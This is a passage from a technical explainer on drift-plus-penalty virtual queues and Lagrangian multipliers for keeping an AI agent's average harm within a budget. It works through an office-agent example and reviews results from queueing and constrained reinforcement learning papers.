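Suppose the agent can settle an invoice in two equally useful ways. It can email the supplier to confirm the bank details, with an expected harm of 0.04 points from misdirected messages and 0.01 from wrong payments. Or it can pay using the details on file, with an expected harm of 0.05 from wrong payments. If the message queue stands at 30 and the payment queue at 10, the queue-weighted harm is 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 for emailing and 0.5 for paying, so the agent pays. If the payment queue climbs to 40, the totals become 1.6 for emailing and 2 for paying, so the agent emails. The agent shifts toward the kind of harm with more room left in its budget.

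The office may care more about one kind of harm than this allows for. *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization* (2010) gives each squared queue its own positive weight in the Lyapunov function. The rule then multiplies that queue's price by the weight, which in effect gives each kind of harm its own *V*. With a weight of 4 on messages, the email in the last example would cost 5.2 and the agent would go back to paying. Weighting changes the excess but not the allowance, because a queue with a weight of 4 reaches the same price at a quarter of the reading.

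Putting too much weight on one queue can destabilize another. *Lightweight Quantum Agent for Edge Systems* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies wireless devices that have to keep up with incoming data on limited average power. Its method multiplies everything that enters the energy queue by a scaling factor. With a factor of 1, the energy penalty was too weak, while with 500 or 1,000 the data queue grew without limit. The Lyapunov function squares the queues, so a factor of 500 can give the same energy use 250,000 times as much weight, which helps explain why the range is so wide.

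### Choosing *V*

The office could sensibly start with how much excess it could accept. If that is 5 points and the long-run price is about 75, *V* should be about 5/75, or 0.067, and the agent will start checking after about 167 tasks. The office can only guess the price before the agent has run, so it would have to revise *V* later.

The length of the job also matters. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent that always acts directly builds up a reading of only 30. If *V* is above 0.4, the first switch requires a higher reading than that, so the agent would finish the job without the queue affecting any decision.

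A similar limit appeared in a simulated factory network. *Lyapunov Optimization based Queue-aware Traffic Shaping for 5G-TSN in Industrial Environments* (2026) simulated a five-second blockage of a wireless link for 25 values of *V* between 0.1 and 100. Up to a *V* of 2.37, the video queue peaked at close to 2*V*, as the theory predicts. Above that, the prediction no longer held because the camera could produce only so much video during the blockage, and eventually the peak stopped rising. The paper settles on a *V* of 0.5, well inside the predictable range. Staying well inside that range is probably a good principle for harm too, though an office can't run repeated trials with real harm to find where the range ends.

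*V* also has a lower limit, which depends on what the office enters in the queue. The calculations for the office agent used expected harm, so the reading moved in small steps. Suppose instead that the office enters actual harm, and that the 0.05 points come from one mistake in 1,000 that causes 50 points of harm. With *V* at 0.01, the first mistake raises an empty queue to about 50, far above the referral threshold of 7, and the agent sends roughly the next 2,150 tasks to a person. With *V* at 1, the same mistake leaves the reading below 75, and the agent's behavior doesn't change. It starts checking only if a second mistake follows within about 1,250 tasks. Neither response looks right for a single misdirected email. Entering expected harm avoids these swings, but the queue is then accurate only if the estimates are.

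Huang, Llorca and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient and Reliable Cloud Network Control for Mission-Critical Latency-Sensitive Service Chains*, set the scale of *V* by dividing a typical queue size by a typical cost coefficient, then tune it with a unitless factor, usually between 1 and 10. This gives *V* the right units, but finding the typical values still requires a trial run.

*V* can change with the queue. *Splitwise* (2025), which divides the work of running a language model between a local device and the cloud, lowers *V* automatically as the queue grows. If the office agent's *V* fell this way from 1 toward 0.01, with a reference queue length of 10, the agent would start checking at a reading of about 16 instead of 75. But *Splitwise* multiplies the drift by *V*, while most papers multiply the value or cost by it. A smaller *V* in *Splitwise* puts less weight on the queue, so the formula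 as printed works against the paper's stated aim of prioritizing stability when the backlog is long. Anyone who borrows a formula for *V* needs to know which term *V* multiplies.

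## What is guaranteed when conditions stay the same

The office agent found the best mix of direct actions and checks without knowing it in advance, and its queue settled near 75*V*. A general theorem gives similar results for any set of options, as long as the tasks are i.i.d. The agent's average value is within a constant divided by *V* of the best possible, written O(1/*V*), and its average queue is at most roughly proportional to *V*, written O(*V*).

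"Best possible" means the best fixed randomized policy that meets the allowance. This policy does not depend on the queue, like the benchmark in the early network proofs. In the office example, it acts directly on a random quarter of tasks and checks the rest. When tasks are i.i.d., no policy that meets the allowance can beat this benchmark in the long run, even with perfect memory and full knowledge of the probabilities.

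### The gap in usefulness

The proof follows Neely's 2014 analysis and starts from the drift inequality above. Let *u*\* be the expected value of the best fixed policy and *h*\* its expected harm, which is at most *b*.

1. In the form that led to the rule, the inequality is Δ(*t*) − *V* × value ≤ *B* + *Q*(*t*)(expected harm − *b*) − *V* × value.
2. The agent picks the option that makes the right-hand side smallest. Putting the fixed policy's numbers there can't make it smaller, so Δ(*t*) − *V* × value ≤ *B* + *Q*(*t*)(*h*\* − *b*) − *Vu*\*.
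3. Since *h*\* is at most *b* and the queue is never negative, the middle term is zero or less. That leaves Δ(*t*) − *V* × value ≤ *B* − *Vu*\*.
4. Add this up over *T* steps and take expectations. The drifts add up to the final value of the Lyapunov function minus its starting value. The starting value is zero and the final value can't be negative, so *V* × total value ≥ *TVu*\* − *TB*.
5. Divide by *TV*. The expected average value is at least *u*\* − *B*/*V*.

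Step 2 uses the i.i.d. assumption, because the fixed policy's expected harm is *h*\* at every queue reading only if the next task doesn't depend on the past. If high readings tended to come just before a run of risky payments, the fixed policy's expected harm would exceed *b* when *Q* was large, and step 3 would fail.

The size of possible harms affects the guarantee through *B*, which is half the average squared difference between harm and allowance under the worst option. If the office enters expected harm in the queue, the worst option is acting directly, and *B* is ½ × 0.03² = 0.00045. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 points of value per task, *V* has to be at least 0.0045, and at that value the queue settles near 0.34 points. If the office instead enters actual harm, with one mistake of 50 points in 1,000 direct actions, *B* rises to about 1.25, even though the expected harm of every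 option is the same. The same guarantee then needs a *V* of 12.5, and the queue fluctuates around 940 points, or about 19 misdirected emails.

Neely's proof only requires the average squared harm to be finite, so it still holds when harm per step has no maximum, provided very large harms are rare enough.

### Slack and the size of the queue

The proof so far needs only a policy that meets the allowance. To keep the average queue proportional to *V*, the standard proof also assumes the Slater condition, which is that some policy keeps expected harm below the allowance by a fixed margin, or slack, *s*. Suppose this careful policy has an expected value of *u*<sub>c</sub>. Comparing the agent with it, instead of with the best policy, gives:

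Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* + *V*(value − *u*<sub>c</sub>) − *sQ*(*t*)

The last term pulls the queue down more strongly as the queue grows. Summing over many steps as before, we find that the expected average reading is at most (*B* + *V*(average value − *u*<sub>c</sub>))/*s*.

For the office, one careful policy is to check every task, which has a value of 7 and a slack of 0.01. The agent's long-run average value is 7.75, so its average reading is at most 0.045 + 75*V*, very close to the level it actually reaches. *Stability and Probability 1 Convergence for Queueing Networks via Lyapunov Optimization* (Neely, 2012) uses the largest possible value of a step instead of the average. That version is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing the average beforehand, but here it gives a bound of about 300*V*.

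Increasing *V* therefore lowers the guaranteed limit on lost value but makes the queue larger. In *Max Weight Learning Algorithms with Application to Scheduling in Unknown Environments*, Neely (2009) proves that letting *V* grow over time can bring average value to the optimum while still meeting the average constraint, but the average queue then typically becomes infinite. For a harm budget, this would mean accepting an unlimited backlog of excess harm for ever smaller gains in value.

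An office with a harmless fallback meets the Slater condition if its allowance is above zero. Referral causes no harm from the agent, so it leaves the whole allowance of 0.02 as slack. The condition fails if the allowance is zero, since no policy can cause less than no harm. It also fails for exact targets, such as a rule that people must review exactly 5 percent of tasks. That rule requires two limits, at most 5 percent and at least 5 percent, and no policy can stay strictly inside both.

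Without slack, the agent can still keep its average harm within the allowance in the long run. By the drift inequality, the expected queue grows no faster than the square root of the number of tasks, so the expected queue per task still approaches zero. But if every option causes more harm than the allowance, the queue grows steadily whatever the value of *V*.

### When the expected harms are wrong

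The agent ranks its options by expected harm, so step 2 fails if its estimates are wrong. Neely's 2009 paper shows how much error is allowed before the guarantee fails. If each estimate is off by at most *e*, the agent may choose an option whose true expected harm is up to 2*e* above that of the least harmful option. This reduces the slack from *s* to *s* − 2*e*, so the constraint still holds if *s* > 2*e*.

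With a slack of 0.02, the office's estimates can therefore be off by almost 0.01. Errors of 0.005 would halve the slack and double the limit on the queue. They would also weaken the guarantee on value by up to 5 points per task, half the difference between the best and worst options. Estimation errors weaken the guarantee on harm much less than the guarantee on value.

Larger errors can break the harm guarantee too. Suppose the office estimates that a check causes 0.01 points of harm and a referral 0.02, when the true figures are 0.03 and zero. When the queue is high, the agent chooses the option with the lowest estimated harm, so it checks every task. Each check adds 0.01 points to the queue on average, and the agent never switches to referrals, which would lower it.

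The office would at least see this queue growing, because the example assumes that the queue records true harm. *When Semantic Communication Meets Queueing* (2026) uses the same arrangement for sending images over a network. The system uses an estimated error probability to choose how to send each image, but its virtual queue records whether an error actually happened. If the office entered the estimates instead, the queue would fall by 0.01 points with every check while the true excess rose.

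An agent that doesn't know its costs in advance could learn them as it acts. Chadaga and Modiano (2025), in *Drift Plus Optimistic Penalty*, study a network that doesn't know its transmission costs and gets noisy observations of them only for the links it uses. Their method assumes that little-used links have low costs, which leads the network to try them. Over *T* steps, its regret, the extra cost compared with a policy that knows everything, grows like √*T* log *T*, so the average extra cost per step goes to zero. The network must have some spare capacity, as in the Slater condition.

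Their method would suit an office that doesn't know how useful each option is, but it would be a poor way to learn about harm, since the agent would favor the options whose dangers it knew least about. Neely's 2009 method instead tries options at random on a small share of steps. This avoids a bias in agents that learn only from the options they choose. After one bad result, such an agent may avoid an option for a long time, so that result remains its latest evidence about the option. But for a harm budget, random trials still mean taking some risks just to measure them.

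### How long the average takes to settle

The guarantee on average harm takes time to become useful. For a single queue, Neely's 2014 analysis shows that the expected average excess after *T* steps is at most

(*Vμ* + √(*V*²*μ*² + 2*BT*))/*T*

where *μ* is the long-run price of harm, 75 in the office example. This proof needs such a price to exist, which is a weaker assumption than the Slater condition.

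Suppose the office wants both value and harm to be accurate to within a small ε, up to a constant. The usefulness gap is *B*/*V*, so *V* has to be about 1/ε, and the queue grows to about *μ*/ε. The office then has to spread the queue over about 1/ε² tasks to bring its contribution to the average down to about ε. This number of tasks is the convergence time, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many tasks.

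For example, with *V* at 1, the office agent builds up 75 points of excess, and its average harm comes within 0.002 points of the allowance after 37,500 tasks. With *V* at 10, it builds up 750 points of excess and takes 3.75 million tasks to come within 0.0002 points of the allowance.

In general, no algorithm can do much better. Neely's 2026 paper on tasks of varying length cites a proof that 1/ε² is the best possible convergence time for a related problem, maximizing reward per unit of time. Convergence time is measured from a known start, and recovering from an unannounced change is harder. Some problems, including the office example, are easier. Even a small *V* eventually gives the best mix there, so the office can keep *V* at 0.01. Average harm then comes within 0.002 points after 375 tasks and within 0.0002 after 3,750.

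If a deployment ends early, the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. Suppose the office replaces its agent after 1,000 tasks. With *V* at 1, the agent has acted directly every time and is 30 points over budget, an average of 0.03 points per task. The theorem still holds, but it only limits the average excess to 0.15 points per task, which is more than any option can cause. With *V* at 0.01, the limit is 0.002 points per task and the actual average excess is 0.00075.

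To be at most 10 percent over budget after 1,000 tasks, the agent can build up only 2 points of excess, so *V* should be at most about 0.027. If nobody knows when the deployment will end, planning for an early date is safer, since this agent loses very little with a small *V*.

### The run that actually happens

These guarantees apply to the average over many possible runs, but the office gets only one run. Over 1,000 direct emails, the expected number of mistakes is one, but the chance of two or more is about 26 percent.

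Keeping expected harm within an allowance on every step doesn't guarantee that average harm will stay within it over a long run. Neely's 2012 paper gives an example in which the possible harm grows as it becomes rarer. On step *n*, the harm is *n* points with probability 1/(2*n*), and otherwise zero. On step 1,000, for instance, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of 1,000 points. Expected harm is half a point on every step, so an allowance of half a point holds in expectation. But harmful steps keep occurring forever, and each brings the average so far to at least 1 point per step, twice the allowance.

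Neely's main result rules this out by assuming that the average fourth power of each step's harm stays below a fixed limit. The office's emails meet this assumption because no mistake counts for more than 50 points. Under this assumption, the long-run average harm in the actual run meets the allowance with probability one. If the Slater condition also holds, average value comes within *B*/*V* of the best, again with probability one.

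A guarantee "with probability one" still sets no limit on how long the average takes to settle. *A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2015) provides a limit, assuming a fixed maximum for the harm on any step and some slack. Once the queue is above a level proportional to *V*, it tends to fall by at least half the slack per step, so much higher readings become exponentially less likely. With a single constraint, average value and harm are both within about ε of their targets after (1/ε²) log²(1/δ) steps, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Increasing certainty therefore adds much less time than increasing accuracy.

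The constants matter a great deal, however. For the office agent with *V* at 1 and mistakes of 50 points, the paper's formulas give a 99 percent probability that the queue is below about 3.6 million points. The agent would have to complete about 180 million tasks before that bound limited the average excess to 0.02 points per task, which is still double the allowance.

The office can get a far better limit because its fallback, referring a task, adds nothing to the queue. With *V* at 1, the agent refers every task once the queue passes 700. A single mistake adds at most 50 points, so the queue can never pass 750. After 37,500 tasks, the average excess is at most 0.02 points in every run. According to the 2012 paper, networks that can control incoming traffic often have a fixed ceiling like this, which is perhaps the strongest form of stability.

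The ceiling depends on the lowest expected harm that the office assigns to any useful action. If the office rates a task at 0.001 points of harm for 10 points of value, the agent won't refer that task until the queue passes at least 10,000. If the office rates a task as harmless, the agent never refers it, and mistakes on such tasks can push the queue up without limit.

### What the average leaves open

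The theorem doesn't limit the harm on any single step, and it only loosely constrains the worst harm that could happen. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a million points of harm adds a millionth of a point to expected harm and half a point to *B*, so an agent could take that chance on every task and stay well within its budget.

Nor is there a lifetime total. At 0.02 points per task, a million tasks allow 20,000 points of harm, equivalent to 400 misdirected emails.

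Even the word "violation" can hide a lot. Cumulative violation lets restraint on one step offset excess on another. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, point out that a system can break its limit on many steps and still score well on this measure, which makes it suitable only for limits that are cumulative by nature. They use a stricter measure, the hard cumulative violation, which adds up the excesses and ignores steps below the allowance. (Their paper calls this stricter measure "cumulative constraint violation", so the name alone doesn't tell a reader which one a paper uses.)

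Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, square each excess before adding, which puts more weight on large ones. Here are the three measures for four steps with an allowance of 1 point:

| Harm on each step | Cumulative violation | Hard cumulative violation | Sum of squared excesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
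| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

If the last pattern repeats for 1,000 steps, the cumulative violation is still zero, but the hard cumulative violation is 750. Squaring can also understate small excesses. An excess of 0.1 points on each of 100 steps gives a hard violation of 10 but a squared total of 1.

Yi and colleagues keep the hard violation low with a counter that adds each excess and never falls. With one choice of settings, the hard violation over *T* rounds grows only like the fourth root of *T*, while regret against the best fixed decision grows like the square root of *T*. But in their problem the limit is a known function of the decision, so a learner could in principle obey it in every round.

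The office can't do this if it counts actual harm, because each misdirected email adds almost 50 points to the hard violation and later caution doesn't reduce it. If it counts expected harm, it can avoid any hard violation by never acting directly, since only direct actions exceed 0.02 points. The best policy without direct actions is to check every task, which lowers the average value from 7.75 to 7. That loss may be worth accepting when later restraint doesn't help the person already harmed.

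### What a safety officer could claim

All the claims below hold only if the counter includes every harm at its true size. Claims that depend on estimates or on i.i.d. tasks are marked.

| Guarantee | Conditions | What a safety officer could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm so far is at most *b* + *Q*(*T*)/*T* | None beyond a complete record | "Average harm to date is no higher than this figure." |
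| Expected value is within *B*/*V* of the best fixed policy | I.i.d. tasks, finite average squared harm, correct estimates, a policy that meets the allowance | "We expect to lose at most this much usefulness compared with the best policy that meets the budget." |
| Expected average queue is at most proportional to *V* | The same, plus the Slater condition | "We expect the average backlog of excess harm to stay below this level." |
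| Expected value and harm are within about ε of their targets after about 1/ε² tasks | I.i.d. tasks, finite average squared harm, correct estimates, a long-run price of harm | "If the deployment lasts this long, we expect average harm to be close to the allowance." |
| Long-run average harm in the actual run meets the allowance | I.i.d. tasks, correct estimates, a limit on the average fourth power of harm | "If this agent ran forever, it would meet its average." |
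| Average harm in the actual run is close to the allowance by a stated task, with a stated probability | I.i.d. tasks, correct estimates, a maximum harm per step, the Slater condition | "There is at least a 99 percent chance that average harm will be below this figure by then." |
| The queue never passes a ceiling *C* | A maximum harm per step, and a harmless fallback that the agent always uses above a known reading | "No run of *n* tasks can cause more than *nb* + *C* points of harm." |

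## Queues and multipliers in reinforcement learning

The guarantees for i.i.d. tasks no longer apply when an agent's choices change later tasks. Suppose a contractor needs one document from a folder. The office agent can share the whole folder, which is worth 10 points and has an expected harm of 0.001 points today. The open folder then adds 0.002 points of expected harm to each of the next 50 tasks, for a total of 0.101 points. The agent can instead send only the document, which takes longer and is worth 8 points, with an expected harm of 0.002 points and no later effects.

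With a weight of 75 per point of harm, the step-by-step rule gives 10 − 0.075 = 9.925 for the folder and 8 − 0.15 = 7.85 for the file, so the agent shares the folder. Counting the later harm would lower the folder's score to about 2.4. The virtual queue records this harm as it happens, but nothing connects it to the folder. As the queue grows, the agent becomes more careful with emails and payments. It would still share the next folder at any weight, because sharing the folder has the lower immediate harm.

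*Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks* (2009) deals with this problem in networks by measuring drift over whole frames, which end when the system returns to a known condition, so later effects within a frame are counted. Reinforcement learning is more general. It trains a policy by trial and error, and the learner estimates the total reward and total harm likely to follow each action. With good estimates, it would count all 0.101 points against the folder.

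### The multiplier as a slow queue

The learner still needs a price for harm. The usual method subtracts λ × harm from the reward, where λ is the multiplier. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no separate limit. Since nobody knows the right price in advance, the learner adjusts it after each training episode, which is one complete run of the task:

λ ← max(λ + α × (harm in the episode − limit), 0)

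Here α is a step size. If a virtual queue *Q* starts at zero and updates once per episode, with the episode's limit as its allowance, multiplying its update rule by α gives exactly the rule above. Therefore λ always equals α × *Q*. The multiplier in the drift-plus-penalty rule is *Q*/*V*, so α plays the same role as 1/*V*. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Discrete Optimal Control* (2017) traces this connection through earlier work on queues and optimization.

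The slower updates change the agent's behavior. Suppose each episode has 1,000 of the office agent's standard tasks, so the limit is 20 points, and α is 1. Assume the learner always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. That policy is to act directly on every task when the multiplier is below 75 and to check every task when it is above 75.

| Episode | Price | Policy | Expected harm |
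|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | act directly | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | act directly | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | act directly | 50 |
| 4 | 90 | check | 10 |
| 5 | 80 | check | 10 |
| 6 | 70 | act directly | 50 |
| 7 | 100 | check | 10 |
| 8 | 90 | check | 10 |
| 9 | 80 | check | 10 |
| 10 | 70 | act directly | 50 |

From episode 6 on, the learner repeats one episode of direct action and three of checking. The per-task queue produced the same mix and the same average harm of 20 points per episode. But the learner now goes through 1,000 tasks before it switches, and one episode in four has two and a half times the permitted harm. With α at 0.01, the multiplier would stay within 0.5 of 75 after reaching it, but harm would still jump between 10 and 50 points per episode.

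Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain such swings using control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier acts as integral control, which responds to the running total of past errors. This total stays high for some time after harm has fallen, so the multiplier overshoots. They add one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast harm is rising. This gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

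Later tests were less favorable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this method and an ordinary multiplier, even after extensive tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and shows that the two older update rules are special cases of it. It reports less oscillation, though so far only in simulation.

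### Triple-Q

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, brought the virtual queue into reinforcement learning under its own name. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, is for limits that require a minimum of something, which they call utility. In an office, that could be the number of tasks that people review. For each action, Triple-Q learns one estimate of the total reward to come (a "Q-function" in reinforcement learning) and another of the total utility to come. The third "Q" is a virtual queue that tracks the shortfall in utility. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest

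estimated total reward + (queue/η) × estimated total utility

This is the drift-plus-penalty score with long-run estimates in place of one-step values, and the constant η takes the place of *V*.

Updating the queue too often gives the learner no time to find the best actions for the current multiplier, while updating it too rarely leaves the learner optimizing for the wrong multiplier for a long time. Triple-Q therefore updates its queue once per frame of many episodes. Over 100,000 episodes, each frame has 1,000 episodes, so the queue changes only 100 times, and η is 10. The algorithm also resets its learning rates at the start of each frame, and it aims slightly above the required minimum so that the queue overestimates the shortfall.

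Triple-Q's regret over *K* episodes grows at most like *K*<sup>0.8</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the Slater condition holds and *K* is large enough, its constraint violation is zero, both in expectation and with high probability. Algorithms that first learn a model of the environment have lower regret, of order √*K*, but their constraint violation can also grow like √*K*. Triple-Q needs no such model and takes little more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning.

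However, "large enough" is very demanding. For a toy problem with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a slack of 1, the theorem's formula requires more than 10<sup>42</sup> episodes. The theorem shows how the method scales, but no office could rely on its guarantee of zero violation.

### Errors that cancel across episodes

Triple-Q's "zero violation" refers to cumulative violation, so careful episodes can offset harmful ones. In the table above, episodes 6 to 9 have a cumulative violation of 30 − 10 − 10 − 10 = 0 but a hard cumulative violation of 30.

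Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that every regret bound then known for algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier together allowed this kind of cancellation. A better proof wouldn't solve the problem, because the policies themselves oscillate. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the same point about the algorithms it reviews, where the oscillation keeps individual policies from approximately meeting the limit. When Müller and colleagues simulated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the standard algorithm kept violating its limit for as long as it ran. Changing the learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but not smaller.

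Their repair rewards the policy for some randomness and makes the multiplier lose a small fraction of its value after every episode, like the shrinking queue in *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning*. The randomness lets the office agent change its behavior gradually as the multiplier rises, instead of switching all at once when it reaches 75. For example, if the weight on randomness is 0.1, the agent acts directly on a quarter of its tasks when the multiplier is about 77.7. The learner can then settle on the right mix within each episode.

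The shrinking multiplier, like the shrinking queue, can hold steady while some excess continues. Müller and colleagues reduce this excess by using weaker corrections when they plan for more episodes, but this also slows learning. They prove that the hard violation grows at most like *K*<sup>0.93</sup>, compared with √*K* for the measure that allows cancellation. Lowering the bound on the average excess per episode tenfold therefore takes roughly 10<sup>14</sup> times as many episodes. The simulated algorithm did much better than this bound, but only with hand-tuned settings.

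A low hard violation doesn't make every episode safe, because the measure adds up each policy's expected harm, and a single episode can still go badly. Müller and colleagues also point out that, without further assumptions, a learner in an unknown environment can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. This is a strong reason to train an office agent on simulated mail and payments first.

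### Including the price in the state

If the agent trains in a simulator, harm during training doesn't matter, but the office still has to choose which policy to deploy. Stopping the learner in the table after episode 6 gives an agent that always acts directly and breaks the budget, while stopping after episode 7 gives one that always checks. Freezing the multiplier at exactly 75 doesn't help either, because the two options then have the same score, so the scores don't determine how often the agent should use each.

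Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of the same problem. A robot moves between a base and two regions, and it can only get from one region to the other through the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Each step at the base earns 1 point, and each step in a region earns that region's price:

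- If both prices are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is every second step. The two regions then share only half of its time, when they need two-thirds.
- If one region's price is above 1 and higher than the other's, the robot stays in that region forever.
- If both prices are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, including those that break the limits.

Fixed multipliers therefore cannot pick out the right policy. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step is simple and would work, but under fixed multipliers it never scores higher than every alternative.

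They solve this by adding the price to the state, alongside variables such as the robot's position, and training one policy for a range of prices. After training, the policy stays fixed but the price keeps changing, so the robot switches between regions as its shortfall in each one rises and falls. The price is again a scaled virtual queue, now updated during deployment.

If the Slater condition holds, rewards are bounded, and each price update uses an accurate average, the long-run limits hold with probability one. Average reward is within α*B*²/2 of the best possible, where *B* here is the largest possible gap between a step's result and its target. This matches the earlier *B*/*V* bound, with α in place of 1/*V*. In a larger simulation, a robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and it met all four targets in each of 100 runs.

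The fixed policy also responds faster. In the three-place example, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran a standard learner, which adjusts its policy gradually while the multiplier changes. At one point in that run, the multiplier for one place passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts (short training runs), but the policy switched only after about 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in between.

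*Saute RL* adds the remaining safety budget, rather than a multiplier, to the state. On a simulated driving task, its average safety cost during training was 0.22, compared with 16.65 for an ordinary multiplier. The multiplier's cost was above 64 in the worst 1 percent of cases, while *Saute RL*'s cost was zero in at least 99 percent of cases. Task scores were similar. Adding the budget to the state probably isn't the only reason for the lower cost, because the method also puts an extremely large penalty on exceeding the budget.

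Recent theoretical results also support putting the record of harm in the state. Each change in a multiplier changes the learner's reward function, which makes its earlier estimates less accurate. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies tasks that continue without resets and attributes its regret bound, which grows like *T*<sup>2/3</sup> over *T* steps, to the multiplier. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid the problem by adding the cumulative violation to the state. With their method, regret and violation both grow only like √*T*. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

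The method resembles drift-plus-penalty with planning added. At each step, it subtracts from the reward the increase in a function of the cumulative violation. This function is zero when the violation is negative, quadratic for small positive violations, like the usual Lyapunov function, and linear for larger ones, which caps the penalty per unit of added violation. In ten simulations of 32,000 steps, the method had lower regret and lower violation than an earlier multiplier method.

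This method would be hard to apply to an office. The learner has to know in advance how much harm each action causes in each state, and there must be few enough states to list. The record can also fall below zero, so a long harmless period builds up credit that offsets a later burst of harm.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tests a changing multiplier on policies that face new tasks after training. The method keeps the trained network fixed and makes each action less likely according to its predicted cost times the multiplier, which starts at zero and changes after each episode. Average cost was lower than for a similar policy without this adjustment in all five simulated environments, but final reward was also lower in four of them.

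However, average cost doesn't show how often or how far each policy went over budget. With a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the adjusted policy went over in 18 percent of episodes, compared with 36 percent for the other policy. But it exceeded the budget by about 12 units each time instead of 6, so the total excess was about the same. The adjustment also uses only the predicted cost of the next step, so it would have the same difficulty with the contractor's folder as the step-by-step rule.

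### The "Lagrangian or Lyapunov?" study

Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) compared multipliers and virtual queues directly in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*. They simulated a mobile network with three base stations and 20 users over 10,000 time slots. To save energy, each station could be active in at most 60 percent of slots, and each user could switch stations at most 149 times. The main score was higher when service was fast and fair within every window of 1,000 slots, so a long interruption lowered it even if average service was good.

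Every trained policy used the same network model and learning algorithm. Jeong and colleagues tried three ways of measuring usefulness at each slot, and tested each one once with multipliers and once with queues to weight budget use. The multipliers changed only between episodes, while the queues started every episode at zero and changed after every slot. Policies with multipliers received the remaining budgets as inputs, and policies with queues received the queue values.

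The study also shows how much planning ahead matters. A controller that used queue prices without any learning, picking the best-scoring action in each slot, ran out of energy early and left 38 percent of slots with no active station. A trained policy with the same kind of queue prices and the same measure of usefulness left 7.6 percent of slots with no active station.

The untrained controller failed because its queue grew too slowly. Suppose that being active is always worth *G* to a station. Each active slot uses 1 unit of energy against an allowance of 0.6, so the queue rises by 0.4. The controller keeps the station on until the queue reaches *G*, which takes *G*/0.4 slots. If *G* is above 2,400, the station uses up its 6,000 active slots before the queue is long enough to turn it off. The office agent had the same problem when *V* was too large for the length of its job.

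A trained policy can save energy earlier because it has learned what a rising queue leads to. But it loses the guarantee from the i.i.d. proof, because that proof requires the agent to pick the best-scoring option every time. Jeong and colleagues instead assume a limit on the average of the queue reading multiplied by the excess, and then measure that average. Over 10,000 slots, it was 28 and 39 for the two trained queue policies they measured, compared with 463 for the untrained controller. This supports the assumption for those runs but doesn't prove it for longer ones.

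The queue policies trained much faster. They trained for 10 episodes, and one had nearly reached its final performance after the first. Most of the multiplier policies needed 70 episodes for their multipliers to settle. For two of the three measures of usefulness, final scores under the standard budgets were similar, with no statistically significant difference. For the third, the penalty for leaving users without service was so large that it outweighed the queue term, and the multiplier policies did much better.

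The two methods also used their budgets differently over time. In one comparison, the queue policy switched stations at a nearly even pace after about 1,000 slots. The multiplier policy switched too often for the first 8,000 slots, because a fixed multiplier gives the same total penalty whether the switches come early or late.

Queues did worse when budgets were tight or episodes were short, because the price had less time to rise. Jeong and colleagues then retrained one queue policy with its energy price multiplied by 8, which has the same effect on the energy limit as dividing *V* by 8. The table gives the share of slots with no active station.

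| Setting | Queue, original price | Queue, price × 8 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Stations active at most 50% of the time | 17.2% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 2,000 slots instead of 10,000 | 16.4% | 8.3% | 5.4% |

The higher penalty removed most of the queue's disadvantage, and in the standard setting the queue policy's main score was significantly better than the multiplier's. A factor of 16 improved results little further and left some energy unused. But finding a good factor takes extra training. Trying four penalty levels at 10 episodes each takes 40 episodes, much closer to the multiplier's 70.

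Neither kind of penalty weight kept every run within its budgets, so Jeong and colleagues also used action masking, which removes actions that would exceed a budget. A station without enough energy for another slot had to turn off, and a user with no switches left could request only the station that had served them last. The researchers trained the policies without masks, so that the policies could learn from violations, and applied the masks when comparing the trained policies.

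In a separate test without the masks, at least 96 percent of runs broke a budget under every trained policy. This is less surprising given that each run had 23 budgets. If budgets failed independently and each held in 87 percent of runs, about 96 percent of runs would still break at least one. But the result shows that a penalty that works well on average can be almost useless for enforcing a hard limit.

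Masking worked here because the system knew exactly how much of the budget each action would use before taking it. An office agent rarely knows in advance how much harm an action will cause. The masks also didn't spread the budget over time, so a station that ran out early stayed off for the rest of the run. An office agent with a hard limit and a poorly set penalty on budget use could use up its whole budget on Monday and have to refer every risky task for the rest of the week.

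### Another use of Lyapunov functions

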